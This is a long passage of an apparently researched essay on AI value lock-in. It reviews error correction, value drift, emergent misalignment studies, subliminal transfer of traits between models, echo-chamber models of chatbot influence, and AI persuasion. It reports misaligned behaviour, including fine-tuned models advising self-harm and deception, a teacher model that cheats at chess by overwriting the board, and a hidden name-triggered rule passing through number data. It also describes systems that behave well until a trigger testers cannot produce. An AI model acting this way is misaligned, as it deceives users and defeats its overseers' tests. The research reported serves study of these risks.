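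Majority voting fails when one event, such as a fire in a data centre, damages every copy at once, so the copies must be kept in different places. Suppose there are five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of destruction on any day, and workers replace a lost copy within a day. The chance of losing all five on any given day is one in a million billion, which adds up to about 0.04% over a billion years.

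That leaves worldwide catastrophes and deliberate action. Error correction does not stop an owner from changing the file, because it preserves the changed version as faithfully as the original.

### Keeping a mind instead of a text

A written creed stored this way would also survive, but its readers would still disagree about what it required. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing a mind. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a technology invented long after their deaths. But if founders stored an AGI that had discussed difficult cases with them at length, their successors could start it up centuries later and ask it to rule on a new dilemma.

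A whole-brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a founder's own brain, would have drawbacks as a record of the founder's values, and nobody can make one yet. People want things for themselves, so a thousand copies of one ruler might each want to be the ruler. Human values also shift with hunger, age and social pressure. For these reasons, Finnveden and colleagues mainly have newly designed systems in mind.

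Nobody yet knows how to give an AGI exactly the goals its makers intend, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. The AI systems would need only human-level ability, and they could be slow and expensive because a dominant institution could ban rival systems. Their values would only have to be close to the founders'. Suppose a ruler keeps 90% of his aims when he hands over to a machine that never needs a successor. With human successors who each kept 97% of the aims they received, only 74% would remain after ten successions.

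### What error correction leaves unprotected

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its program correctly. But an AI system can still change as a result of processing its data exactly as designed. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges this limitation and discusses it in a long section.

An AI system that runs an institution has to learn new facts about the world and better rules of thumb for dealing with them, and learning alters something inside it. Human values seem to be spread over many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. In an AGI built like that, a lesson about how to negotiate or how to run a prison could also change the system's goals. If its goals were instead stored in a separate file that learning never touched, its owners could avoid the problem by protecting that file.

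Goals can also shift when the concepts used to state them change. Suppose founders instruct a system to guarantee one vote to each person, and two centuries later software minds can make a thousand copies of themselves overnight. The instruction is unchanged, but what it requires now depends on what counts as a person, and the system has to settle that using ideas the founders never had. AI researchers call the general problem an ontological crisis, in which an agent's picture of the world changes so much that the terms of its goals no longer refer clearly to anything.

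Even rare drift matters over long periods. Suppose each year of learning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of moving a system's values outside the range its founders would have accepted. The system then has about a 37% chance of staying within that range for 10,000 years and a 0.005% chance of doing so for 100,000. Even if the stored weights survived a billion years without an error, these odds would not change unless somebody went back to those weights.

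There is some reason to expect AI systems' values to drift less than people's. Evolution probably gave humans values that respond to hunger, age and social pressure because those responses helped our ancestors, and designers needn't build them into a machine. But people also change their values when they learn something or hear a new argument, and a system that never did either would be of little use.

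### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for drift is for the institution to run a new copy of the original system when a hard case comes up, and tell it only what the case requires. This copy has had no chance to drift, but it doesn't know what has happened since the founding, and whoever briefs it can sway the ruling by choosing what to include and in what order. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and letting them argue about which briefing is fair. Frequent restarts suit routine work better than research or diplomacy, where a system may need years of accumulated knowledge.

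An institution could also keep many experienced copies and follow the majority. This protects against random drift for the same reason it protects against flipped digits. But copies of one system that read the same books and face the same events don't err independently. If there is a 2% chance that a persuasive argument in their shared reading will win over all of them, adding more copies can't bring the risk below 2%.

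Supervision deals with some of these shared errors. Copies that have learned less check the work of copies that have learned more, and stop anything that looks dangerous. These supervisors can only judge what they understand, so the institution might have to hold back improvements in its own AI. Testing can also fail, because a system could behave well until it received a signal that testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Supervisors might get round this by reading the system's internal computations, if anyone learns to do that reliably.

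The most drastic option is to ban some kinds of philosophy and, if necessary, new technology. One difficulty is that a filter for dangerous arguments has to process enough of an argument to recognise it. New technologies also raise moral questions, so it would be hard to ban moral inquiry and still allow invention. Stopping invention as well could make it impossible to leave Earth before it becomes uninhabitable.

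If AI systems have interests that matter morally, endlessly restarting and testing them could also be a great wrong, as the essay acknowledges.

None of these methods helps if the original was flawed. Suppose the founders' system has a flaw that makes it find one bad argument convincing. Every fresh copy has the same flaw, so restarting and voting will produce the same mistake. An institution could therefore act against its founders' intentions even if the system never drifted.

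Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, accepts that error correction would make a regime run by AI unusually stable. It looks for ways to break that stability, such as making a ruling AI system restart at regular intervals, adding random noise to its weights or designing it to wear out. A restart might give others a chance to act before the system regained control. But the system would come back with its earlier values, which is why Finnveden and colleagues recommend restarts. Designing the system to wear out is closer to the death of a human ruler, provided that its successor isn't another copy.

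### Firms, cities and old software

In his Overcoming Bias review, Hanson argues more broadly that immortality is far from enough to make values stable. He cites clubs and cities as well as firms and nations, and notes that individual people change their values within a single life. Software never dies of old age, yet it changes too, and old programs tend to stop working properly, which programmers call software rot.

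A reader of the review replied that firms do age, because founders leave, know-how gets lost and bureaucracy sets in. A stronger reply is that although a firm has no fixed lifespan, its people do. Its values are mostly those of its staff and owners, who retire, die or sell their stakes, while rivals and customers push it to adapt. Cities and nations change for much the same reasons. Lock-in is supposed to remove these forces, so organisations that were exposed to them are weak evidence of how an organisation without them would behave.

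A program from 1985 still gives the same results on a machine that imitates 1985 hardware. Programmers edit it when its surroundings change and it no longer fits them, so the changes Hanson mentions mostly come from people who chose to make them. This answers him on whether a file can stay the same. It also suggests why owners might not want it to, because a system with a frozen outlook would become less useful as the world changed. To keep it useful, they would have to keep editing it or stop the world from changing.

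Hanson's best example is individual people, who change without anyone replacing them. In the American panel surveys such changes were usually small, but those panels covered four years, and an AI official might serve for thousands of years.

Finnveden and colleagues agree with Hanson that immortality alone wouldn't keep an AI's values fixed, so they add restarts, votes and supervision. Hanson's deeper doubt is about value modularity, the idea that an AGI could keep its values in a separate part of itself that learning doesn't change. Finnveden and colleagues leave that possibility open but don't rely on it. Researchers can already test whether present systems have this kind of separation.

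### How narrow training changes a model's values

The weights of a current language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, normally stay the same while people use it, and each new conversation starts from the same stored file. Developers change the weights through further training, which can also change the model's values. Continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning.

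In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that users electrocute themselves and arguments for wiping out humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces bad behaviour well outside the subject of the training.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect more carefully. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 narrow data sets that were known to produce it, which gave 104 altered models. They then tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 test items, and left out any item on the subject of the training. For 12 of the data sets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. Two other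 AI models graded the responses, and the researchers measured each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 10% to 55%, for example, is a shift of 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 data sets.

| Model | Average shift, all eight behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
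| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

In most of these models, values and skills are not separate. A lesson on one subject changed how the model behaved on many others. Control models hardly changed, so the effect came from the content of the lessons rather than from training itself.

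Several things limit the result. Deception was already common before the extra training, with rates between 46% and 70%, so a shift of 0.425 can mean a rise from 60% to 77%. Ministral, the most affected model, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect damage instead of changed values. The researchers trained each combination only once. Qwen3.8-27B's score of almost zero is weak evidence of a cure, because the model's unusual design may have meant that the fine-tuning method left much of it unchanged.

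The near-zero shift in the controls is encouraging for an institution that wants to prevent drift, because it suggests that ordinary, decent lessons leave values roughly where they were. But Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which examples that each looked harmless, such as statements of artistic taste, produced emergent misalignment. Supervisors who approved every lesson individually could still miss their combined effect.

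Short tests can also miss drift. Most earlier studies judged models by their answers to the same eight questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of altered models with identical scores on those questions, but in 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

There is some evidence that testers could predict misalignment before it appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity in response to a test question, recorded before training on a narrow task, helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

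### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a new model, the student, on the output of an older one, the teacher. This practice is called distillation. If a teacher prefers owls and writes sequences of numbers, a student trained on those numbers can come to prefer owls too, even though the data never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

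In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits could pass in the same way. They altered a teacher so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game against a computer opponent, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They then trained students on 100,000 number sequences the teacher had written. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before this training. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher, or from teachers altered at random, cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

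Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names. So a hidden rule can pass from one model to another through data in which a person would find no names or French.

The copying in these experiments is far from exact. The chess students inherited about 53% of the gap between the original model and the teacher. If each student taught the next and always passed on the same proportion, about 28% of the gap would remain after two generations and 15% after three, though the experiment had only one generation of students. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which used 30 favourite colours as the traits, students often picked up colours similar to the teacher's favourite as well as the favourite itself.

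How well a preference passes from one model to another depends heavily on how closely the two are related. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports experiments that passed animal preferences between small models that differed in known ways. For each kind of pair, the table shows how often the student's preference rose above that of every comparable control model, and the typical rise in those cases.

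| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

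Some preferences passed between unrelated models, but weakly and in a minority of runs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between two larger models from different families, OLMo and Qwen.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it results from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. A student that had learned to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of answers under the instructions used in its training, but in only 12.9% without those instructions, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Tang and colleagues did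 get transfer when they retrained all the weights, but their model had only 160 million weights, far fewer than the models Nief and colleagues used. Nobody can say whether size explains the difference until someone runs the same test on models of both sizes.

Subliminal learning could make some values more persistent, because a developer who builds each new model from the same base and trains it on its predecessor's output may pass on traits that nobody meant to keep. It could also disturb values by spreading an accidental fault through a whole line of models.

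### Values over a long conversation

A model's behaviour can also change during use, even though its weights stay the same. It responds to everything said so far in a conversation, so by the end of a long one it can behave differently than it did at the start.

In one test in *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers instructed a model only at the start of a 100-turn conversation to lean strongly towards or against benevolence. Both leanings faded towards neutral, and the leaning against benevolence faded slightly faster. The conversations in *Model vs. User* (2026) showed a similar decline even when nobody had steered the assistant. They began with a strong expression of the value the assistant model favoured, then settled at a milder level in the direction the user was pulling.

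Drift of this kind doesn't seem to grow without limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes conversations in which models gradually departed from the user's original instructions, but the drift levelled off and reminders reduced it. The two-parent model of human learning levels off in a similar way.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave AI systems 1,200 personas based on real respondents to the World Values Survey, each with assigned values, and had them debate topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers in about 4,000 conversations. After each conversation, the system stored a summary of the discussion and its effect on the persona's values, which it used in the next. Only 2–7% of personas drifted, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the beginning. The low drift rate is therefore weak evidence of how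 well AI systems hold on to values, since many personas had never taken on the ones they were given. Playing a role is also different from holding values that a developer has trained into a model.

A user can undo all of this drift by opening a new conversation. This is a small version of the restart that Finnveden and colleagues propose, and it has the same drawback, that the model forgets everything it learned in the old conversation. A system that carries notes from one conversation to the next, as the personas did, loses some of that protection but keeps more of what it learned. These tests lasted for at most a few hundred exchanges, so we can't tell from them what years of continuous work would do.

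### One model replaces the next

In the experiments, the values that last longest are those in the weights, but companies replace the weights often. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, after 22 months. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT, its chatbot, in February 2026, after 21 months. If each model serves for about two years, a company will go through about a dozen in a human generation of 25 years. Even if each new model kept 95% of what was distinctive about its predecessor's values, only about 54% would be left at the end of that generation.

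A new model isn't a copy of the old one. Developers often train it from new starting weights, on more data and with different methods, and subliminal learning is weakest between models that differ in these ways. Whether the new model's values resemble the old one's then depends mostly on whether developers want them to and how well their training works. Parents are in a similar position, but developers can test the result far more thoroughly and start again if they dislike it.

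Developers' aims also change. In 2023 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a list of principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a much longer document that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants, and said it expected to revise that too. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024 and had revised it several times by the end of 2025. The United States Constitution, by comparison, has had 27 amendments since 1789.

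People at the companies choose to make these revisions, so they aren't drift on the companies' part. They also don't count against the claim that lock-in is feasible, because rivalry and rapid progress drive the turnover. A company that kept its 2024 model would lose its customers to competitors with better ones. A power with no rivals wouldn't face that pressure, and once progress had slowed, it would have little to gain from a new model. But the turnover does show that exact copying alone doesn't fix values. The owners also have to want the same values to continue, and so far they have preferred better models to unchanged ones.

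A retired AI model can be run again if someone keeps its weights, so its judgement need not be lost for good, as a person's is at death. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back within days after users protested. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express. Whoever holds such weights in fifty years could run a model from 2024 exactly as it was, with whatever values its training gave it.

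## Shared AI models and the diversity of opinion

AI systems can affect how open human values stay before anyone gives them authority over a court or an army, because people already ask them for advice. In December 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people alive, and more than 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The weekly count had passed one billion in August. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, an OpenAI product manager describes users who began with writing and coding and now also ask about health and money.

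Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in October that the Gemini app had reached one billion users (Business Standard, *Google revenue misses estimates despite 25% growth; Alphabet shares fall*, 2026). These are monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November.

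All these figures come from the companies, and they shouldn't be added together, because many people use more than one service and the companies count in different ways. The totals also include both people who want a recipe and people who want to know whether to leave their husbands. But even if only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users asked for that kind of personal advice, that would be 12 million people a week. A popular model answers people in most of the world's countries at once, so a slight leaning in its answers could matter more than the same leaning in any human teacher.

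### How opinions return to the people who held them

Developers first train a chatbot on a vast amount of human writing, then adjust it using people's judgements of which answers are better. Users read its answers and sometimes adopt the opinions in them. They then write essays and posts and rate more answers, and developers use some of this material to train the next model. Because companies replace their models often, this cycle could repeat many times in one human generation.

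Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the feedback loop between chatbots and their users can act as an echo chamber. Users tend to see a chatbot as an independent third party, so they become more confident when it agrees with them. Developers also treat users' preferences as independent, although earlier models helped to form them. Both sides then count the same opinion twice, as if it came from two independent sources.

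### When the echo outweighs the evidence

Their formal model has *N* members, one AI and *N* − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step every member takes a new measurement, which is noisy but right on average. Anyone who relied only on their own measurements would get closer and closer to the truth. But the AI also takes in everyone's current estimate, and each person takes in the AI's estimate but not other people's.

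Members weight each estimate by the confidence behind it, discounted by how much they trust its source. Confidence builds up as follows:

person's confidence = own evidence + λ₂ × AI's previous confidence

AI's confidence = own evidence + λ₁ × sum of all the people's previous confidence

Here λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person, which stands for how strongly developers train it on people's preferences, and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means treating the other's confidence as equal to one's own, and a trust of 0.1 means dividing it by ten.

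Suppose every person gains one unit of confidence. The AI picks up λ₁ units from each of them, which makes (*N* − 1)λ₁ in total, and passes a fraction λ₂ of this back to everyone. After one round trip, each person has received

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units of confidence that came from the group's own earlier opinions. If this product is greater than 1, the echo grows on every trip. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of settling on the truth. If the product is 1 or less, the group is certain to reach it.

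With 100 people (so *N* is 101) and a trust of 0.1 each way, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. The echo neither grows nor fades, and the group still converges on the truth, though its confidence rises much faster than its evidence justifies. With a trust of 0.11 each way, the product is 1.21 and the group ends up confidently wrong.

| Product | What happens to an old measurement's echo | Where the group ends up |
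|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | It fades, so old and new measurements end up with equal weight | The truth |
| 1.0 | It stays constant, so older measurements count for more, but no batch dominates | The truth, with too much confidence |
| 1.1 | It grows by 10% on every round trip | A false value |

The last row shows how a group can become stuck while it is still collecting good evidence. At a product of 1.1, the measurements from the first ten round trips keep about 61% of the total weight however many measurements follow, and those from the first 25 keep over 90%. Chance errors in the earliest measurements therefore largely determine the final answer.

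Taken literally, the formula implies that the world passed the threshold long ago, because with 1.2 billion users, a trust of about 0.00003 in each direction would be enough to cross it. Qiu and colleagues reject this reading because people trust each member of a group less as the group grows. For example, a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends.

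How a model learns from a crowd matters more than the size of the crowd. If the AI learns only the average opinion and gives it the weight of a single voice, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is λ₂. The group then goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves, whether there are a hundred of them or a billion. If training instead treats a billion similar opinions as a billion separate pieces of evidence, the group can go wrong with very little trust in the AI. Real training probably lies between the two, and Qiu and colleagues don't estimate where.

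Some forces outside the model work against the echo. People check facts, and developers train some abilities against tests that don't depend on human opinion, such as whether a computer program runs. Users who knew that a chatbot had learned from people like them could also give its agreement less weight. Qiu and colleagues do not settle how strong these forces are.

### From facts to values

The theorem is about estimating a fact, and its proof assumes a single true number that everyone's measurements reflect. Whether it also applies to values depends partly on what values are.

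If there are moral truths, and people's experiences give them imperfect evidence of those truths, the theorem applies fairly directly. Someone who sees a slave whipped, for example, learns something about slavery. But if a trusted adviser mostly repeated a society's earlier opinions back to its members, they could discount what they saw and remain confidently wrong about slavery.

If there are no moral truths, a society can't converge on a false value, but part of the result still holds. Early opinions would keep most of the weight, so later experience would hardly change the society's values. This is closer to a loss of plasticity than to an error. The conclusion that everyone converges is less secure, because the model assumes that everyone is looking for the same answer. Landlords and tenants may disagree about property rights because their interests differ, and using the same chatbot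 needn't change that.

People also don't always treat other people's values as evidence. A woman who wants to stay single has little reason to change her mind when she learns that most chatbot users favour early marriage, unless she cares about fitting in. Many people do want to fit in, and conformity could produce a similar echo even if nobody double-counts evidence.

In the chains of learners that Griffiths and Kalish studied, a population's starting point eventually stopped mattering, and the population returned to whatever its learners found natural. In the echo model with high trust, a population stays tied to its starting point because one source pools everybody's opinion and repeats it to all of them. Shared AI models could therefore preserve unusual values that would have drifted back towards familiar ones if only parents had taught them.

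### Simulated users and real ones

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with 100 simulated people, each played by OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-Nano. The researchers took opinions on four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The topics were whether public discourse had become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, and Citizens United, the American court ruling on campaign spending. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read all 100 opinions and issued a combined view. Each simulated person then updated their opinion according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority.

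Opinions converged on all four topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups ended up near 0.1 or 0.9, and this pattern held across eight runs. In the Ginsburg case, the simulated people began in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they were clustered around 0.9.

Feedback alone doesn't explain that result, because the group would have settled near 0.5 if the authority had simply averaged people's opinions. Something else pushed it towards one end, perhaps a bias in the model that played every part. The simulated people also shared that model's tendencies and met no new evidence, which made agreement easier than it would be among real people. The simulation shows that a trusted summary can eliminate disagreement among copies of one model, but not how quickly this would happen among humans.

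To study real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. It covers 167,062 users and 837,989 conversations over a year. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use and extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest. They then grouped related concepts into clusters, and those into larger clusters, to form a tree. They were most interested in the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

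The paper's main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts. If the typical pair shares only the root of the tree, diversity is 1. If everyone mentions the same concept, it is 0. In a tree of a million concepts where the typical pair shares a cluster of a thousand, it is 0.5.

Over the year, diversity in value-related topics fell among people using GPT-4, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have learned to take advantage of the chatbots' versatility. They also considered whether some kinds of work had moved from one model to the other, but this wouldn't explain why the two groups differed so much on moral and political topics.

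The second test used the dates when the website switched to an updated version of a model. If new versions carry users' opinions back to them, the trend in diversity should bend downwards at each switch. It did at all three dates with enough data, although another measure moved slightly upwards at one of them. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for language, time and other factors. Diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two.

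Three dates are very few, and anything else that changed around the same time could have caused the bends. The study also measures which subjects people wrote about, so diversity would fall if users asked more often about the same election, even if they disagreed about it as much as before. A bend immediately after an update may only mean that people used the new version for different things. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are best placed to run.

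Research on recommendation systems gives reason for caution here. Researchers worried for years that the systems on sites such as YouTube would trap people among opinions they already held. Some experiments found this effect and others didn't, and systematic reviews haven't settled the question.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

Companies increasingly adapt chatbots to individual users. OpenAI's "dots", for example, are always-on personal agents that can watch a user's email and calendar. If every user had their own version, a single shared opinion would be less of a danger. Qiu and colleagues reply that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

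Their formula suggests that small ones would be harder to create. With one person and one assistant, the product is just λ₁λ₂, so one of the two must trust the other more than itself. But developers often design personal assistants to defer to their users, so such a pair could easily meet that condition.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine a different risk of personal assistants. They are researchers at Google DeepMind, and in their model each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values, based on past behaviour. As the user's values change, the picture lags behind and pulls the user back towards it. Meanwhile experience draws the user towards the values that work best in current conditions. Leaving out friends and neighbours, the equations are:

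change in user's values = α × (assistant's picture − user's values) + w × (best values − user's values)

change in assistant's picture = u × (user's values − assistant's picture)

Here α is how strongly the assistant influences the user, *w* is how readily the user learns from experience, and *u* is how quickly the assistant updates. If conditions change at a steady speed, the user ends up a constant distance behind. Measured in time, the lag is

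(1 + α/u) / w

Without an assistant it would be 1/*w*. An assistant with a strong influence and an outdated picture can make it several times longer.

The assumption that society changes independently of what people think is unrealistic. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also let institutions move towards the population's average values at a rate κ. Users who lag behind then hold back institutions, and institutions that move slowly give users less to catch up with. They call this "double stagnation". If outside forces such as technology would otherwise push change along at speed *v*, society actually changes at

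v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/u)]

The table uses their default value of 0.05 for *w* and, for illustration, the same value for κ.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's updating (*u*) | User's lag behind a steadily changing world | Speed of change when institutions follow users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 steps | 50% of *v* |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 33% of *v* |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 14% of *v* |
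| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 33% of *v* |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 steps | 45% of *v* |

In all these cases the assistant slows change without stopping it. If the assistant keeps updating, users eventually catch up after a sudden change, although in one case strongly influenced users were still far behind when the simulation ended. Values become permanently stuck only if the assistant stops updating. With α at 0.1 and *w* at 0.05, users would then move only a third of the way towards the new best values and stay there.

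Users may not notice the problem. The model assumes that people keep using an assistant as long as its picture of values matches their own, and the two can match closely even when both are outdated. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and flattery makes it worse by hiding any mismatch.

In the model, the "best" values are those that bring people the most success in current conditions, so any lag counts as a loss. The researchers acknowledge, however, that resisting a social change can sometimes be a moral duty. An assistant that slowed a population's growing approval of a dictatorship would be helping that population.

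In Qiu and colleagues' model, the group gets stuck when the AI learns too readily from its users, whereas in Tomašev and colleagues' model, users get stuck when the AI learns from them too slowly. The results differ because the models treat confidence differently. In the first, the echo makes people ever more certain, so new experience affects them less and less. In the second, people respond to experience as readily after a thousand steps as at the start. It therefore matters a great deal whether using AI makes people more certain of their views, which experiments can test.

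An assistant that holds each user to their own past would preserve differences between people but make each person slower to change. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues find that values set by the developer instead pull everyone towards the same centre, even if users have little influence on one another.

### Evidence of growing uniformity

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence on three kinds of diversity. The evidence is strongest for language. Text from language models varies less in style and vocabulary than human writing, and college application essays written by models most resemble those of affluent applicants. The variety of styles has also fallen on Reddit and in scientific papers since chatbots spread. Part of the explanation is that models predict likely next words,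 which favours common phrasing, and that training on human ratings narrows their range further.

The evidence on perspectives is thinner. Models asked for their opinions tend to give answers typical of wealthy Western countries. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Indians who wrote with an AI's help about subjects such as food produced essays more like those of Americans, with fewer references to local rituals and symbols. Using AI for one session may change what people write without changing what they value, but their readers see only the essays. If millions of people wrote this way, children would learn from a more uniform set of texts even if no adult's values had changed.

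Anderson and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT to think of ideas came up with more of them, but different users' ideas were more alike. Migration can have a similar effect when it mixes societies, benefiting each person but reducing variety across the group. Someone in a village where everyone agrees may hear more opinions from a chatbot than from the neighbours, but if people in every village talk to the same chatbot, they may all hear the same few opinions.

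Sourati and colleagues think the documented harms outweigh the evidence that AI has increased diversity. Several of the findings on style come from their own earlier work, and they point out that nobody has followed users over long periods to see whether the effects last. Global media and the spread of a few large languages had also reduced linguistic variety before chatbots existed, so it is hard to tell how much of the recent change is due to AI.

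### Persuasion as a source of change

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence that AI can change people's opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had volunteers write about social media with an AI assistant that secretly favoured one side. Both the volunteers' writing and their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side. Fisher and colleagues (2025) reported that Democrats and Republicans who discussed unfamiliar political issues with a slanted model tended to move towards its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's.

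Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and education, it was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments the same year, with nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues, and found that tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Training a model specifically to persuade mattered more, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

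In most of these experiments, the researchers told the AI which side to take. The experiments show what a company or government could do with a popular chatbot if it wanted to, which is part of the problem of concentrated power. They are weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, in which the user chooses the subject and the developer usually tries to keep the model neutral.

Ordinary chatbots, however, tend to agree with their users, and this can also influence opinion. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that a short conversation with a flattering chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the flattering one more. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the echo is dangerous because people become more certain, so this result favours their model over one in which people stay equally open to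 experience.

Persuasion can also loosen fixed opinions. Costello and colleagues (2024) had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that answered their specific arguments. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. Lasting changes of mind were much rarer in the American panel surveys that Kiley and Vaisey studied. If AI could change moral convictions as effectively, it might partly make up for slower generational turnover in a long-lived population.

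AI persuasion that weakens belief in a conspiracy theory may not change values, because evidence can undermine a factual belief but not a conviction that family comes before ambition. Two months is also too short to show that a change is lasting. If persuasion does work on values, the most important question is who or what chooses the direction. Thousands of independent advisers would push people in different directions, but a few similar models could make values change faster while leaving them less varied than before.

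### Whether rival companies keep opinions apart

Qiu and colleagues' model has only one AI, but people can choose among several. Suppose 100 people use four AI systems, again with a trust of 0.1 each way. If each system serves and learns from its own 25 people, the product is 0.25 in every group and everyone reaches the truth. Even if trust were high enough for groups to go wrong, they would probably settle on different errors, which would preserve some variety of opinion.

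The result reverses if all 100 people consult all four systems and every system learns from all 100 people. The product is then 4, because each opinion returns through all four systems. If people divided their trust equally among the four, the product would be 1, as with a single AI. Competition therefore helps only to the extent that the systems differ in their users, their data or their developers' aims. In practice, developers train on much of the same public text, and some use text that other models generated.

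Models from competing companies can also share a leaning. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, collected 5,728 real dilemmas, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, from four Reddit advice forums. They used GPT-4o to name the value behind each option and sorted the values into four broad groups. They then asked GPT-4o, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash to choose between the options. For each pair of groups, they counted how often each model picked the option representing one group over the other.

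All three models least often chose Benevolence & Connection, which includes loyalty and care for others. They favoured Exploration & Growth over it, both overall and in nearly every forum. The models adjusted to context, giving more weight to security in a forum for women's questions than in one about careers. But someone who asked two companies' chatbots whether to leave home for a new job would often have heard the same advice.

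The study doesn't compare these choices with what most people would have advised, so the models may only be repeating a preference common among the people who wrote their training data. It also treats each option as expressing a single value, though staying in a small town might reflect loyalty, fear or cheap rent. And it measures what models choose, without following anyone who took their advice. Even so, the three models come from companies in two countries with very different governments, which should have made their advice differ more than it did.

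## Concentrated power and institutions enforced by AI

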